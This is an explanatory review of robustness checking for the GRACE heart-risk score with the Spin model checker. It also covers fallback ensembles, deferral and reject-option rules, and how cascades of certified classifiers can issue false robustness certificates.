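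Here is an invented patient, scored with the table of Sousa and colleagues and the thesis's threshold of 145:

| Factor | Value | Points | Range | Most points in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 55 | 36 | 51–59 | 36 |
| Heart rate | 87 | 7 | 82–92 | 13 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 121 | 37 | 118–124 | 47 |
| Creatinine | 1.1 | 8 | 1.0–1.2 | 11 |
| Killip class | I | 0 | fixed | 0 |
| Heart stopped | no | 0 | fixed | 0 |
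| ST-segment deviation | yes | 30 | fixed | 30 |
| Markers of heart damage | yes | 15 | fixed | 15 |
| **Total** | | **133** | | **152** |

The patient's score of 133 is low risk, but scores within the box go up to 152, which is no longer low risk, so the prediction fails the check. Anyone who can fill in the "Points" column can also fill in the last column.

The table also shows how many measurements would have to change to alter the prediction. The patient is 12 points short of the threshold. Blood pressure could add 10 points, heart rate 6 and creatinine 3, so no single change is enough, but lower blood pressure and a faster heart rate together would be. A check that varied one measurement at a time would have wrongly passed this patient. The doctor finds the smallest number of changes needed by adding the largest possible increases first.

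The shortcut relies on each factor contributing its points independently of the others. Suppose a different score gave 10 points for a blood pressure below 120, and 10 points for a heart rate above 90 when the blood pressure is 120 or more. In a box that includes blood pressures on both sides of 120, each rule can contribute 10 points, but no patient can get both. Adding the two maxima gives 20, which is too high. The check would still be sound, but it would reject some stable predictions. The same happens if doctors exclude unlikely combinations from the box, because the factors then no longer vary independently.

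Even so, an ordinary program could try all 2,079 combinations. Exhaustive search becomes impossible only with many more inputs, such as twenty measurements with nine values each, which have about 10¹⁹ combinations. Spin would not help there either, because it also visits states one at a time. Verifying a classifier with that many inputs, or a neural network, requires tools that handle whole sets of inputs at once, such as symbolic model checkers and constraint solvers, which Martins lists as future work.

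A model checker does have one advantage over the sum, because it examines a program rather than a points table. The sum will not reveal whether the program adds up the right points.

### What a counterexample tells a doctor

A doctor can do little with "Not confident" alone. The synthetic patient adds a reason, such as "this patient would be high risk with a blood pressure of 119 instead of 121". *Model Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* makes the general case for such output, arguing that a low error rate does not show how the errors arise, while formal verification can describe the conditions under which a model breaks its specification.

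The reason is more useful for some factors than for others. A nurse can repeat a blood pressure reading in a minute, and a laboratory can repeat a creatinine test. If the second blood pressure reading is 128, the box no longer reaches the band below 120, and the prediction may now pass. If it is 117, the score itself changes. There is no comparable test to repeat for age, so a doctor who learns that a 48-year-old patient would be high risk at 50 learns mainly that the GRACE table has a step at 50.

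Every counterexample here describes only the score, not the patient's real danger, which does not jump by 14 points overnight. A doctor might reasonably treat such a patient as a borderline case, but could also have concluded that from the total of 140.

Spin normally stops at the first counterexample, which may not be the closest. For the invented patient above, it might return a patient who differs in all four measurements, even though differing in two would be enough. Spin can also list every counterexample, but Martins considers a full list impractical in a hospital. An Italian team was working with the project on turning counterexamples into short rules. For an additive score, sorting the possible increases already gives the shortest explanation.

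### The checks before deployment

Martins also verified GRACE as a whole, along with two simpler heart-risk scores, PURSUIT and TIMI. The checks covered a grid of patients, with ages from 20 to 100 in steps of 10 and similar grids for the other measurements. The GRACE grid has about 5.7 million combinations. Everyone in the same band gets the same points, which makes the coarse grid less of a weakness.

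One check looked for inputs that leave the program without an answer. The first Spin run found one, a patient aged 25. GRACE gives no points for ages under 40, so Martins had written no condition for them, and a Promela program halts if none of its conditions applies. Martins added an "else" branch that does nothing, and Spin then found no more errors. The repair guaranteed that result, because the program can't halt for lack of a matching condition once every set of conditions has an "else" branch.

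The repair can also hide a real mistake. The Python function has one band for ages 40 to 49 and another that starts at 50. An age entered as 49.5 would fit neither and earn no points, fewer than either neighbour. This does no harm because hospitals record ages in whole years. But creatinine is recorded in decimals, and a program with a similar gap between its creatinine bands would give some patients too few points without warning. A grid in steps of 0.1 could miss that gap.

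Another check tested rules that an expert might expect GRACE to obey, and Spin reported no conflicts. Martins could not consult doctors because of the pandemic, and instead derived the rules by inspecting the scores. One rule requires that every patient aged 50 or older with ST-segment deviation and markers of heart damage be classified as high risk.

Adding up the score of one possible patient gives reason to doubt that result. The patient is 50 and has both signs, a heart rate of 60, a blood pressure of 210, a creatinine level of 0.3 and no other problems. In the table of Sousa and colleagues, this patient scores 36 + 30 + 15 + 2 = 83, far below 145. The thesis gives 29 points for age instead of 36, which lowers the total to 76. Unless its table gives at least 69 more points for the other features, the rule is false and Spin should have found a conflict.

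The thesis contains a possible explanation. The program listing for another such rule has misplaced brackets, so the formula reads "if the patient is *always* at least 90 with a Killip class above 2, the label is eventually high risk", where "always" means at every step of the run. Promela sets these variables to zero at the start, so the condition is false at the first step and the formula holds for any program. The brackets are correct in the results chapter, but the thesis doesn't make clear which form Spin checked. In the same chapter, the formula for TIMI patients aged 65 or older mistakenly tests for ages below 65.

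A model checker can run to completion and report no conflicts without proving the intended rule. A simple precaution is to give it a rule known to be false and check whether it reports a conflict.

### What the checks cost

| Check of GRACE | Combinations | States explored | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input gets an answer | about 5.7 million | 125 million | 9,187 MB | 85 s |
| Two expected rules | about 5.7 million | 182 million | 13,150 MB | 235 s |
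| One patient's box (average) | up to 2,079 | 61,036 | 131.5 MB | 0.03 s |

A state is one snapshot of the program part-way through a run, so each combination accounts for a few dozen of them. The check of one patient explored about 2,000 times fewer states than the smaller global check. Almost all the memory it used was overhead, since Spin used 128.7 MB even for a run of 34 states. Spin's own running time for the slowest patient was 0.05 seconds. A real installation would also need a moment to compile the checker for each patient, because the system inserts the patient's data before compiling.

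Global verification can become infeasible for more complex models, as larger neural networks show. Martins takes the gap in computing time as confirmation of this, but GRACE is not an example. Both global checks of GRACE finished on a laptop processor in under four minutes, and a hospital would need to run them only once for each version of the score. The same checks took a few hundredths of a second for PURSUIT and TIMI.

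The run-time check, which takes 0.03 seconds per patient, can't replace the 85-second proof because they verify different properties. The global checks test whether every patient gets an answer and whether certain rules hold. The run-time check tests only whether small changes can alter a label, which the global checks don't cover.

### How the 460 patients fared

Martins and colleagues chose the ranges partly to keep more than 75% of the 460 patients in the "Confident" group, and wider ranges would have made that group smaller. The researchers still call the group's size, 384 of those same patients, an important result that confirms the relevance of their method.

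AI4Europe's *VERIFAI*, the catalogue entry for the released software, describes a tool that estimates whether the confidence level of a single prediction exceeds a safety threshold the user sets. Spin searches a box and reports whether the label changes within it, without estimating a confidence level.

GRACE was right for 57% of the patients who passed and 46% of those who failed. The gap is in the expected direction, but the smaller group had only 76 patients. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about −1 to 23 percentage points, so chance alone could explain it.

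Accuracy also makes GRACE look worse than it is, because the score is better at ranking patients by risk than at dividing them into two groups at 145. One measure of ranking is the C-statistic, the probability that a patient who has the event scores higher than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease*, a 2025 review, reports a C-statistic of 0.75 for GRACE's prediction of death within six months in patients from outside the original data. In the Coimbra data, the cut-off of 145 put almost half the patients in the high-risk group, which produced 199 false alarms.

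The published sensitivities for GRACE are inconsistent. They are 0.79 overall, 0.81 for the patients who passed and 1.00 for those who failed. Every patient belongs to one of the two groups, so the overall sensitivity must lie between 0.81 and 1.00.

The workshop paper reports its rates to four decimal places, which is precise enough to recover the number of patients behind each one. The counts and balanced accuracy below come from this recalculation. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it gives equal weight to the group of patients with an event and the group without.

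| | Passed the check | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 384 | 76 |
| Deaths or heart attacks | 31 | 2 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 25 | 2 |
| Patients without an event | 353 | 74 |
| Of these, labelled low risk | 195 | 33 |
| Accuracy | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Sensitivity | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| F1 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The groups contain 33 events in total, which matches the description of the data, but the overall figures fit 34 events, of which GRACE detected 27. One patient therefore seems to be counted as a missed event in the overall row and as a correct low-risk label in the groups. With 33 events, the overall sensitivity would be 27 out of 33, or 0.82, which would resolve the contradiction.

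A single misplaced patient matters little, but the sensitivity of 1.00 in the second column rests on only 2 events. Martins and colleagues read it as a sign that GRACE tends to predict high risk near its decision boundary. If GRACE had missed one of the two patients, the sensitivity would have been 0.50 and the balanced accuracy 0.47 instead of 0.72. The balanced accuracy gives no evidence that GRACE does worse on the patients who failed the check, and negligible evidence that it does better.

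Martins and colleagues also treat the fall in F1, from 0.23 among patients who passed the check to 0.09 among those who failed, as evidence that the check separates good predictions from bad ones. But F1 depends heavily on how common the event is, and the event was three times as common among the patients who passed (8.1% against 2.6%). If GRACE had the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, its F1 among the patients who failed would still be about 0.09, so the difference in event rates is enough to explain the whole drop.

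The evidence that the check identifies unreliable predictions is therefore the difference in specificity, which was 0.55 for patients who passed and 0.45 for those who failed. GRACE raised somewhat more false alarms near the boundary.

Later work from Coimbra gives another reason not to treat stability as a measure of correctness. Sousa and colleagues compared GRACE with four other models on data from 1,544 patients at a different Portuguese hospital. They scored stability from −1 to 1, based on how often a model gives a patient the same label as other real patients, with more weight on the most similar ones. The most stable model, a decision tree, scored 0.65 but had the poorest balance of sensitivity and specificity. The model with the best balance was no more stable than GRACE, at 0.51. Sousa and colleagues warn that stability is misleading on its own, and say they are still working on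 the reliability of individual predictions.

For a heart patient, the most dangerous mistake is a low-risk label before a heart attack. By the groups' counts, GRACE made that mistake six times, and all six predictions had passed the check. With so few cases, this could easily be bad luck, since a check that failed 76 patients at random would have caught only one of the six on average. But the 41 wrong predictions the check caught were all false alarms, so a second model that took over only when the check failed could not have corrected any of the six missed events.

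## How can the result of the check decide which model answers?

The Coimbra ensemble uses GRACE's prediction for a patient if that prediction passes the robustness check, and otherwise uses the prediction of an unchecked fallback classifier. Martins expected a fallback to help because it could be trained on the hospital's own patients and use information that GRACE does not use, such as smoking or diabetes.

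Martins tried seven fallbacks. Two were the heart-risk scores PURSUIT and TIMI, and the other five were trained on the Santa Cruz data. These five were a decision tree, logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability), k-nearest neighbours (a vote among the most similar known patients), naive Bayes (which treats each feature as separate evidence) and a support vector machine (which fits the boundary with the widest gap between the classes).

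Each of 50 runs randomly assigned two thirds of the 460 patients to training and one third to testing. Deaths and heart attacks were rare, so Martins added artificial examples of them to the training data. The runs used the box from the previous section and a wider one (age ± 6 years, heart rate ± 8, blood pressure ± 9 and creatinine ± 0.3). GRACE answered for 84% of patients with the narrow box and 74% with the wide one.

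The table gives average sensitivity, then average specificity. GRACE alone had 0.79 and 0.53.

| Fallback | Fallback alone | GRACE + fallback, narrow box | GRACE + fallback, wide box |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURSUIT | 0.65, 0.61 | 0.79, 0.55 | 0.79, 0.56 |
| TIMI | 0.72, 0.44 | 0.79, 0.51 | 0.79, 0.51 |
| Decision tree | 0.21, 0.82 | 0.76, 0.59 | 0.68, 0.62 |
| Logistic regression | 0.51, 0.69 | 0.76, 0.57 | 0.68, 0.59 |
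| k-nearest neighbours | 0.29, 0.65 | 0.76, 0.56 | 0.72, 0.58 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.61, 0.45 | 0.77, 0.53 | 0.73, 0.53 |
| Support vector machine | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.76, 0.57 | 0.67, 0.59 |

Martins judged PURSUIT and the decision tree to be the best partners for GRACE. PURSUIT raised specificity by two or three points and left sensitivity unchanged. The decision tree raised specificity by six or nine points but lowered sensitivity by three or eleven points.

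### How much of the gain comes from the check?

These differences are small for the amount of data. A test set held about 152 patients, of whom about 11 had a heart attack or died. PURSUIT therefore avoided three or four false alarms per test set, and a single extra missed event would have lowered sensitivity by nine percentage points. The thesis reports only averages, not how much the runs varied. The 50 runs also reuse the same 460 patients, so repeating the split reduces the effect of any one random split but can't show how the ensemble would do on new patients.

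With the narrow box, the comparison of sensitivities depends only on the two patients with events who failed the check. GRACE had labelled both high risk, so no fallback could do better on them.

The thesis doesn't compare the check with simpler ways of choosing patients for the fallback. One is to choose them at random, and the published averages let us estimate the result. With the wide box, GRACE answers for 74.3% of patients. If a random 25.7% went to PURSUIT instead, the expected specificity would be 0.743 × 0.53 + 0.257 × 0.61, or 0.55. The same calculation gives the last column below.

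| Fallback and box | Chosen by the check | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| PURSUIT, narrow | 0.79, 0.55 | 0.77, 0.54 |
| PURSUIT, wide | 0.79, 0.56 | 0.75, 0.55 |
| Decision tree, narrow | 0.76, 0.59 | 0.70, 0.58 |
| Decision tree, wide | 0.68, 0.62 | 0.64, 0.60 |
| Logistic regression, wide | 0.68, 0.59 | 0.72, 0.57 |

Most of the gain in specificity would have come without the check, because these fallbacks classify fewer people as high risk than GRACE does. The check gave higher sensitivity than choosing patients at random in four of these five rows, all except logistic regression with the wide box. With the narrow box, it sent only two patients with events to the fallback, whereas a random choice of 76 patients would include five or six on average. That may be luck, since a random choice would include two or fewer about 7% of the time.

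An even cruder fallback is a program that calls every patient "low risk" without looking at the data. By the group counts in the previous section, among patients who failed the check, it would be right about the 74 who had no event and wrong about the two who did. The whole ensemble would have a specificity of 0.63 and a sensitivity of 0.76, or 0.74 if the one patient counted inconsistently in the published figures was a missed event. That is about as good as the decision tree with the same box. The results therefore don't show that any trained fallback learned something useful about borderline patients.

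Martins also did not test deferral based on the score's distance from the threshold of 145, which would show whether searching a box adds information beyond the total score. The thesis also does not compare the ensemble with GRACE at a higher cut-off, which would likewise turn borderline high-risk labels into low-risk ones without needing a second model. Martins does suggest using the results to adjust the threshold.

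### When does a fallback raise accuracy?

The ensemble and the first model give the same answer whenever the check passes, so any difference in accuracy comes from the rejected cases. Let r be the share of cases that the check rejects, a₁ the first model's accuracy on those cases and a₂ the fallback's accuracy on the same cases. Then

gain in accuracy = r × (a₂ − a₁).

Neither model's overall accuracy appears in the formula. Whichever model is better overall, the fallback helps if it is more accurate than the first model on the rejected cases and does harm if it is less accurate on them.

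Suppose the first model makes 10,000 predictions, of which 5%, or 500, are wrong. A check rejects 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers. It therefore rejects 400 errors and 950 correct answers, so the first model's accuracy on the 1,350 rejected predictions is 70.4%.

A fallback with 70% accuracy on the rejected cases would get 405 of them wrong. With the 100 errors that the check missed, the total would be 505, slightly more than with no ensemble. A fallback with 90% accuracy on the rejected cases would reduce the total to 235. But these cases tend to be the hard ones, so a fallback that scores 90% on ordinary cases may score much lower on them.

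A more selective check can make the same fallback worthwhile. If the check still caught 80% of the errors but rejected only 2% of the correct answers, it would reject 590 predictions, and the first model would be right on 32% of them. The fallback with 70% accuracy would then reduce the total from 500 errors to 277. The formula also applies when the fallback is a doctor, who has to be right more often than the model on the patients whose predictions are rejected, and has to have time to see them all.

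GRACE was right for 46% of the Coimbra patients who failed the check, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The program that always answers "low risk" would be right for 74 of those 76 patients, and using its answers for them would raise overall accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. This change would remove 41 false alarms but miss two heart attacks or deaths that GRACE had flagged. It is worthwhile only if a missed event is less than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and few doctors would accept that without knowing what each mistake leads to.

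For a medical classifier, it is therefore safer to apply the formula separately to patients with and without an event. The gain in sensitivity is the share of events that the check rejects, multiplied by how much higher the fallback's sensitivity is than the first model's on those events.

### Comparing the two models on each case

The formula describes the average over all rejected cases, but a system has to decide case by case. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for a cascade of two models. The system should use the second model on an input x if

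P(second model is right on x) − P(first model is right on x) > c,

where c is the cost of running the second model, measured in the same units as an error. If running it costs nothing, the system should use whichever model is more likely to be right.

The Coimbra check depends only on the first model. So do most cascades, which usually move to the next model when the current one has low confidence. This can prioritize the wrong patient. Suppose the first model has a 60% chance of being right about patient A and the second has a 55% chance, while for patient B the chances are 70% and 95%. A rule based on the first model's confidence sends A to the second model before B, although only B benefits from the switch.

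Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that such a rule is still as good as the best one if ranking cases by the first model's chance of being right also ranks them by its advantage over the second model. That is true, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every input. They describe three situations in which the rule can fail:

- The second model is a specialist that does well on some kinds of input and badly on the rest.
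- Some labels are so noisy that neither model can predict them, so the system defers those cases for no benefit.
- The data in operation differ from the training data, which makes the first model's confidence misleading.

The second situation seems likely for heart patients. Whether somebody has a heart attack within a month depends partly on chance and on facts that no score includes. A borderline patient may be hard for every model to classify, in which case switching from GRACE to PURSUIT replaces one unreliable prediction with another.

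To address this, Jitkrittum and colleagues use examples with known answers to train a small additional model that estimates the difference between the two models' chances of being right. The system defers when the estimated difference is large enough. This clearly improved results in the three situations above. Fitting such a model to the Coimbra data would be difficult, because the relevant examples are the rejected patients and only two of them had an event.

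### The option of giving no answer

The older solution is to let the classifier refuse. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for this in 1970. For two classes, with a cost of 1 for an error and c for a refusal, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it as follows, where p is the probability of the positive class:

- answer "positive" if p is above 1 − c;
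- answer "negative" if p is below c;
- refuse if p lies between them.

If refusing has a loss of c = 0.2 and a wrong answer has a loss of 1, the classifier answers only when it is more than 80% sure. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general rule, under which the classifier refuses whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from refusing. Under this rule, a missed heart attack can have a larger loss than a false alarm.

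Chow's rule agrees with the rule for cascades when the fallback is equally likely to be wrong on every case. If that probability is 20%, for example, the expected number of errors from passing on any case is 0.2. The rules differ when the fallback is better on some cases than others, because the expected number of errors then depends on the case.

The rule is hard to apply because it needs the true value of p. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and others which found that the rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off. A robustness check measures how close the input is to the decision boundary instead of estimating a probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes abstention as the standard response when a prediction can't be certified.

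Inputs close to the boundary do seem more likely to be misclassified. *RAT* (2025) measured the robust radius, which is how far an input has to move before a neural network changes its answer. Misclassified inputs had a smaller radius than correctly classified ones, and on many benchmarks the radius was better at spotting errors than other common confidence measures. This is stronger evidence for the idea behind the Coimbra check than the 76 patients provide, but it comes from neural networks. The formula also still applies, since the fallback may do no better than the first model on the flagged cases, even when the check spots errors well.

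Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (2025), tested several designs that withhold doubtful predictions. In one experiment on detecting network attacks, a random forest (a large group of decision trees) was wrong 12.3% of the time. Adding a second classifier to screen the inputs and requiring at least 80% confidence cut wrong answers to 2.5% of all cases, but left 22.3% of cases unanswered. The random forest would have been right on 56% of those, so a fallback model would have to be right on more than 56% of them to improve on it. A fallback that was right on 80% would bring the overall error rate to 7%, compared with 12.3% for the random forest alone.

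Khokhar and colleagues also tested the recovery block, the method most similar to the Coimbra design. This decades-old method for making software reliable runs alternative versions of a function in turn until one gives an output that passes the system's check. Khokhar and colleagues recommend starting with models that are rarely wrong when they answer, even if they refuse often, and ending with models that seldom refuse. One version ended with a decision tree that never refused. On the two tabular datasets whose results they plot, this version was right about as often as an ordinary random forest. A similar chain for images behaved much like a single network, with few refusals and many errors.

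A refusal can help identify the correct class. On data from a metro train's air system, nearly all the refused predictions were wrong. Khokhar and colleagues trained a further classifier on the outputs of the others, including their refusals. It learned that a refusal usually meant a fault, and it reached almost perfect accuracy. The program that answers "low risk" for every patient who fails the GRACE check uses the same kind of pattern. This works only with two classes, because with 43 kinds of road sign, ruling out the first answer leaves 42 others.

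### Choosing a model by its record on similar cases

Another family of methods ignores stability and chooses the model that has done best on similar cases. In dynamic classifier selection by local accuracy, the system finds the most similar past cases with known outcomes and uses the model that got the most of them right. The idea dates to at least the 1990s, and *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* (2018) cites a 1999 paper on methods for it.

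The Coimbra group had already built a similar tool for heart patients. As Martins describes it, the tool grouped patients by which risk score had classified them correctly, with a separate group for those whom every score got wrong. For a new patient, it found the most similar group and used that group's score, or the best score overall if the patient most resembled those whom every score got wrong. This method learns from patients' outcomes, which the robustness check doesn't use. However, it needs enough similar patients with known outcomes, and 33 events are few to divide among three scores.

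*Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (Lassance and De Bock, 2026) combines the two ideas. Its robustness measure concerns changes to a model's probabilities, while the patient's data stay fixed. If p₁ is the probability of the most likely class and p₂ is that of the second most likely, the robustness is (p₁ − p₂) / p₁. A prediction with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 scores 0.5. In a two-class problem, p₂ is 1 − p₁, so the measure ranks predictions in the same order as ordinary confidence.

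Their system normally uses whichever model was more accurate on held-back data. It switches to the runner-up only if the runner-up's robustness exceeds the first model's by a large enough factor, also set from held-back data. Unlike the Coimbra check, this rule compares the two models on each case. They tested two ways of setting the factor on 15 datasets. The first beat the best single model on 10 datasets and the second on 11, always by less than half a percentage point. On one dataset, the first way lost 1.4 points of accuracy. META-DES, an established method based on similar cases, also beat the best single model on 10 datasets.

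The advantage was clearer when Lassance and De Bock changed 5% of the training and validation labels at random. Their two methods then beat the best single model on 9 and 12 datasets, while none of the older methods they tested did so on more than 7. Even so, these results suggest that choosing between good models case by case usually adds little, perhaps because the models learned from the same data and make many of the same mistakes.

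### Training a gate

A designer can also train a separate model, or gate, to predict whether the first model will be right. *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, 2024) does this for 43 kinds of German road sign. If the gate's estimate is above 0.9, the first network answers. Otherwise the image goes to a second network, which was trained on the images that the gate rejected and has a gate of its own. Images that the second gate rejects go to a third network in the same way.

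The first network alone was right on 62.5% of 12,630 test images. Its gate passed 7,358 images, of which the network got 90.5% right, and rejected 5,272, of which it would have got only 23% right. When the ensemble had to answer for every image, it was right on 67.3%. The later networks must therefore have been right on about 35% of the rejected images, which is still low but better than the first network's 23%. Because the rejected images made up 42% of the total, this improvement raised overall accuracy by almost five points.

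The gain depended on a weak first network. A network that was right on 95% of road signs would leave fewer errors to correct, and its gate would probably reject a larger proportion of correct answers. Aldomà and colleagues consider it more useful for safety to let the ensemble refuse than to force an answer. When it could refuse, the ensemble was right on 64.1% of images and wrong on 7.9%, and it gave no answer on the other 28.0%.

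A gate learns directly from the first model's successes and failures, so it suits the task better than a stability check. But it is another neural network and can be wrong; the first gate let through 700 misclassified signs. It also outputs only a number, without the counterexample that a failed robustness check can provide.

### Choosing the members before deployment

All the designs so far choose a model while the system is running, but engineers can also use verification earlier, to decide which models belong in the ensemble. *Learning Verifiable Ensembles for Classification Problems with High Safety Requirements* (2010) builds ensembles from small models that each use only a few features. An expert can plot each model and compare it with what is known about the problem before accepting it. One small model may perform poorly, but the ensemble makes up for this. According to Martins, in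 one version of the method a single active submodel is enough to trigger the output, so the output can still be triggered when another submodel fails to respond.

In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) use a neural network verifier to find ensemble members that rarely make mistakes together. Their ensembles average the members' outputs, which helps little if the members fail on the same inputs. Verifying the whole ensemble would take too long because the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of networks, so they examine two networks at a time.

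They train ten networks, pick five as a first ensemble, and find 200 inputs that all ten classify correctly. For every pair of members, the verifier searches a small neighbourhood around each input for a single altered input that both networks get wrong. The share of neighbourhoods with such an input is the pair's mutual error score. A member's uniqueness score is 1 minus the average of its mutual error scores.

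For example, suppose a network shares errors with the other four members in 10, 20, 30 and 40 of the 200 neighbourhoods. Its mutual error scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, which average 0.125, so its uniqueness score is 0.875. The procedure finds a member with a low score, replaces it with a spare network that would score higher, and repeats until no replacement helps or time runs out. All 200 inputs are easy, so errors near them should be rare. Two networks that still make errors in the same neighbourhood probably share a weakness.

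In tests on images of digits and clothing, replacing the weakest members could substantially raise the ensemble's robust accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly throughout their neighbourhoods. The method also did better than alternatives that search for shared errors without a verifier.

Mutual errors matter for a cascade too, because a fallback can't correct a mistake that it also makes. A low mutual error score would be a sensible reason to prefer one fallback over another. But the score would cover only the neighbourhoods that the verifier searched, and the system couldn't use it to choose between two models whose predictions for the next patient differ.

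## Does a verified prediction stay verified inside an ensemble?

When a patient passes the Coimbra check, the certificate guarantees that GRACE would give the same label to every patient in the box. But the hospital acts on the ensemble's prediction, and some patients in the box might fail the check themselves, in which case the ensemble would classify them with the fallback instead of GRACE.

Mangal, Wang and colleagues proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) that a cascade can issue false certificates even if the check on each of its models is sound.

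### Two sound checks, one false certificate

In their definition, each model returns a class together with a 1 if its check passes and a 0 if it doesn't. For an input x, a cascade of models F₁, …, Fₙ returns

- the class and certificate of the first model whose check passes at x, or
- the class of the last model, Fₙ, with a 0, if no check passes.

The cascade therefore declares its answer robust whenever at least one model passes. To show that this is unsound, Mangal and colleagues construct two models and two inputs, x and x′, that are at most ε apart:

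| | At x | At x′ |
|---|---|---|
| First model | high, fails | high, passes |
| Second model | low, passes | low, fails |
| Cascade | low, "robust" | high, "robust" |

Each model on its own is consistent with its certificates, since the first predicts "high" at both inputs and the second predicts "low" at both. The cascade's answer changes because it uses one model at x and the other at x′, and neither model's certificate covers a switch between models.

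Suppose the input is a single measurement and ε is 1. The first model predicts "high" from 10 upwards, and the second predicts "high" from 14 upwards. Both have exact checks.

At 10.8, the first model predicts "high" but fails its check, because it would predict "low" at 9.8. The second model predicts "low" and passes, because everything from 9.8 to 11.8 is below 14. The cascade returns "low" and labels the prediction robust. At 11.2, the first model passes its check, so the cascade returns "high".

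This cascade certifies its answer as robust at every input, even though the answer changes at 11. As explained earlier, no classifier that uses two classes on a continuous range can be robust everywhere. Here, the certificates for inputs from 10 up to 12 are false.

### The patient next door

The same thing can happen in the risk-score ensemble. The following illustrative case is not from the thesis, but it uses Martins's points, threshold and narrow box.

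The patient in the earlier example is 45, and their other factors add up to 125 points. The low-risk prediction passes because every age in the box, from 41 to 49, earns the same 15 points.

A second patient, aged 47 but otherwise identical, is inside the first patient's box, and GRACE gives both the same label. But the box around the second patient covers ages 43 to 51, and from 50 onwards the total is 154, which is high risk. The prediction therefore fails the check, and the ensemble uses the fallback's label. The same happens at 46, 48 and 49, so the ensemble uses the fallback for four of the nine ages in a box where GRACE is "Confident". If the fallback labels any of those patients "high risk", the ensemble's label is not stable in that box.

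Whether this happens depends on the fallback. Martins used Spin to check the rule that PURSUIT labels everyone under 50 "low risk", and found no conflict. If the rule holds, PURSUIT would agree with GRACE at all four ages. A decision tree trained on the hospital's data might not follow such a rule.

### Cascades that claimed too much

Mangal and colleagues measured the certified robust accuracy of the image-classifying cascades that Wong and colleagues published in 2018. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and declares robust. The cascades contained two to seven neural networks, each with a sound check.

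One cascade classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with ε set to 0.1 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Its claimed certified robust accuracy was 96.33%, slightly above the 95.54% of its best single member. But Mangal and colleagues were able to change the cascade's answer on 88.71% of the images counted in that figure by altering them within ε, so its actual robust accuracy was at most 11.17%.

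The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. All figures below are percentages.

| Images and permitted change | Best member, certified | Cascade, claimed | Claims disproved | Cascade, robust at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 per pixel | 95.54 | 96.33 | 88.71 | 11.17 |
| MNIST, 1.58 in total | 43.52 | 75.58 | 44.72 | 43.46 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | 52.65 | 64.87 | 10.47 | 58.15 |
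| CIFAR-10, 36/255 in total | 50.26 | 58.72 | 2.70 | 57.17 |

The last column gives upper limits, because a failed search for a harmful change doesn't prove that none exists.

According to the paper's introduction, the cascades' robust accuracy was almost always lower than the best member's certified accuracy, but the cascade did worse in only 7 of the paper's 15 comparisons, all on MNIST. In all seven CIFAR-10 comparisons, the upper limit on the cascade's robust accuracy was above the best member's certified accuracy, so those cascades may have been more robust than any one member.

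Wong and colleagues trained each later network in a cascade only on the images that the earlier ones could not certify, which may explain part of the difference. In the MNIST cascade with ε = 0.1, the first network correctly certified over 95% of the test images, so the later ones probably learned from a small and unusual set. When all six networks in that cascade voted with equal weight, they were right on only 61.68% of the digits, whereas the best one alone was right on 98.96%. An altered digit that fails the first check therefore goes to networks that are bad at ordinary digits. In the two CIFAR-10 cascades above, the first network left about half the images for the later ones, which gave them a more ordinary sample. But the size of the set can't be the whole explanation. With larger permitted changes, the first MNIST networks also left roughly half the images, and Mangal and colleagues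 still disproved 41% to 89% of those cascades' claims.

### Counting only the votes that cannot move

Mangal and colleagues replaced the fixed order with a vote. Each model has a weight, and the class with the most votes wins whether or not the models behind it pass their checks. The ensemble certifies the result only if, for every rival class,

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for the rival.

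A model that passes its check at x predicts the same class at every x′ within ε, so its vote cannot change. In the worst case, every model that fails its check votes for the same rival class, even if it voted for the winner at x. If the winner would still be ahead, the ensemble's prediction is the same at every input within ε. Certifying the vote this way is sound if the members' checks are sound.

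Suppose five models have one vote each. Three predict "low" with a certificate, one predicts "low" without one, and one predicts "high" with a certificate. The ensemble certifies "low" because 3 is more than 1 + 1. If only two of the four "low" votes had certificates, the comparison would be 2 against 2 + 1, and the ensemble would not certify the result, even though "low" still won four votes to one.

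Voting can also certify more inputs than any single member can. Mangal and colleagues give an example with 100 inputs and three models, each correct and certified on 50:

| Inputs | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | certified | – | certified |
| 26–50 | certified | certified | – |
| 51–75 | – | certified | certified |
| 76–100 | – | – | – |

Two of the three models are correct and certified on each of the first 75 inputs, so the ensemble's certified robust accuracy is 75%. No other arrangement could do better, because the models have 150 certified predictions between them and the ensemble needs two for each input it certifies. If all three models had certified the same 50 inputs, the ensemble's accuracy would have stayed at 50%.

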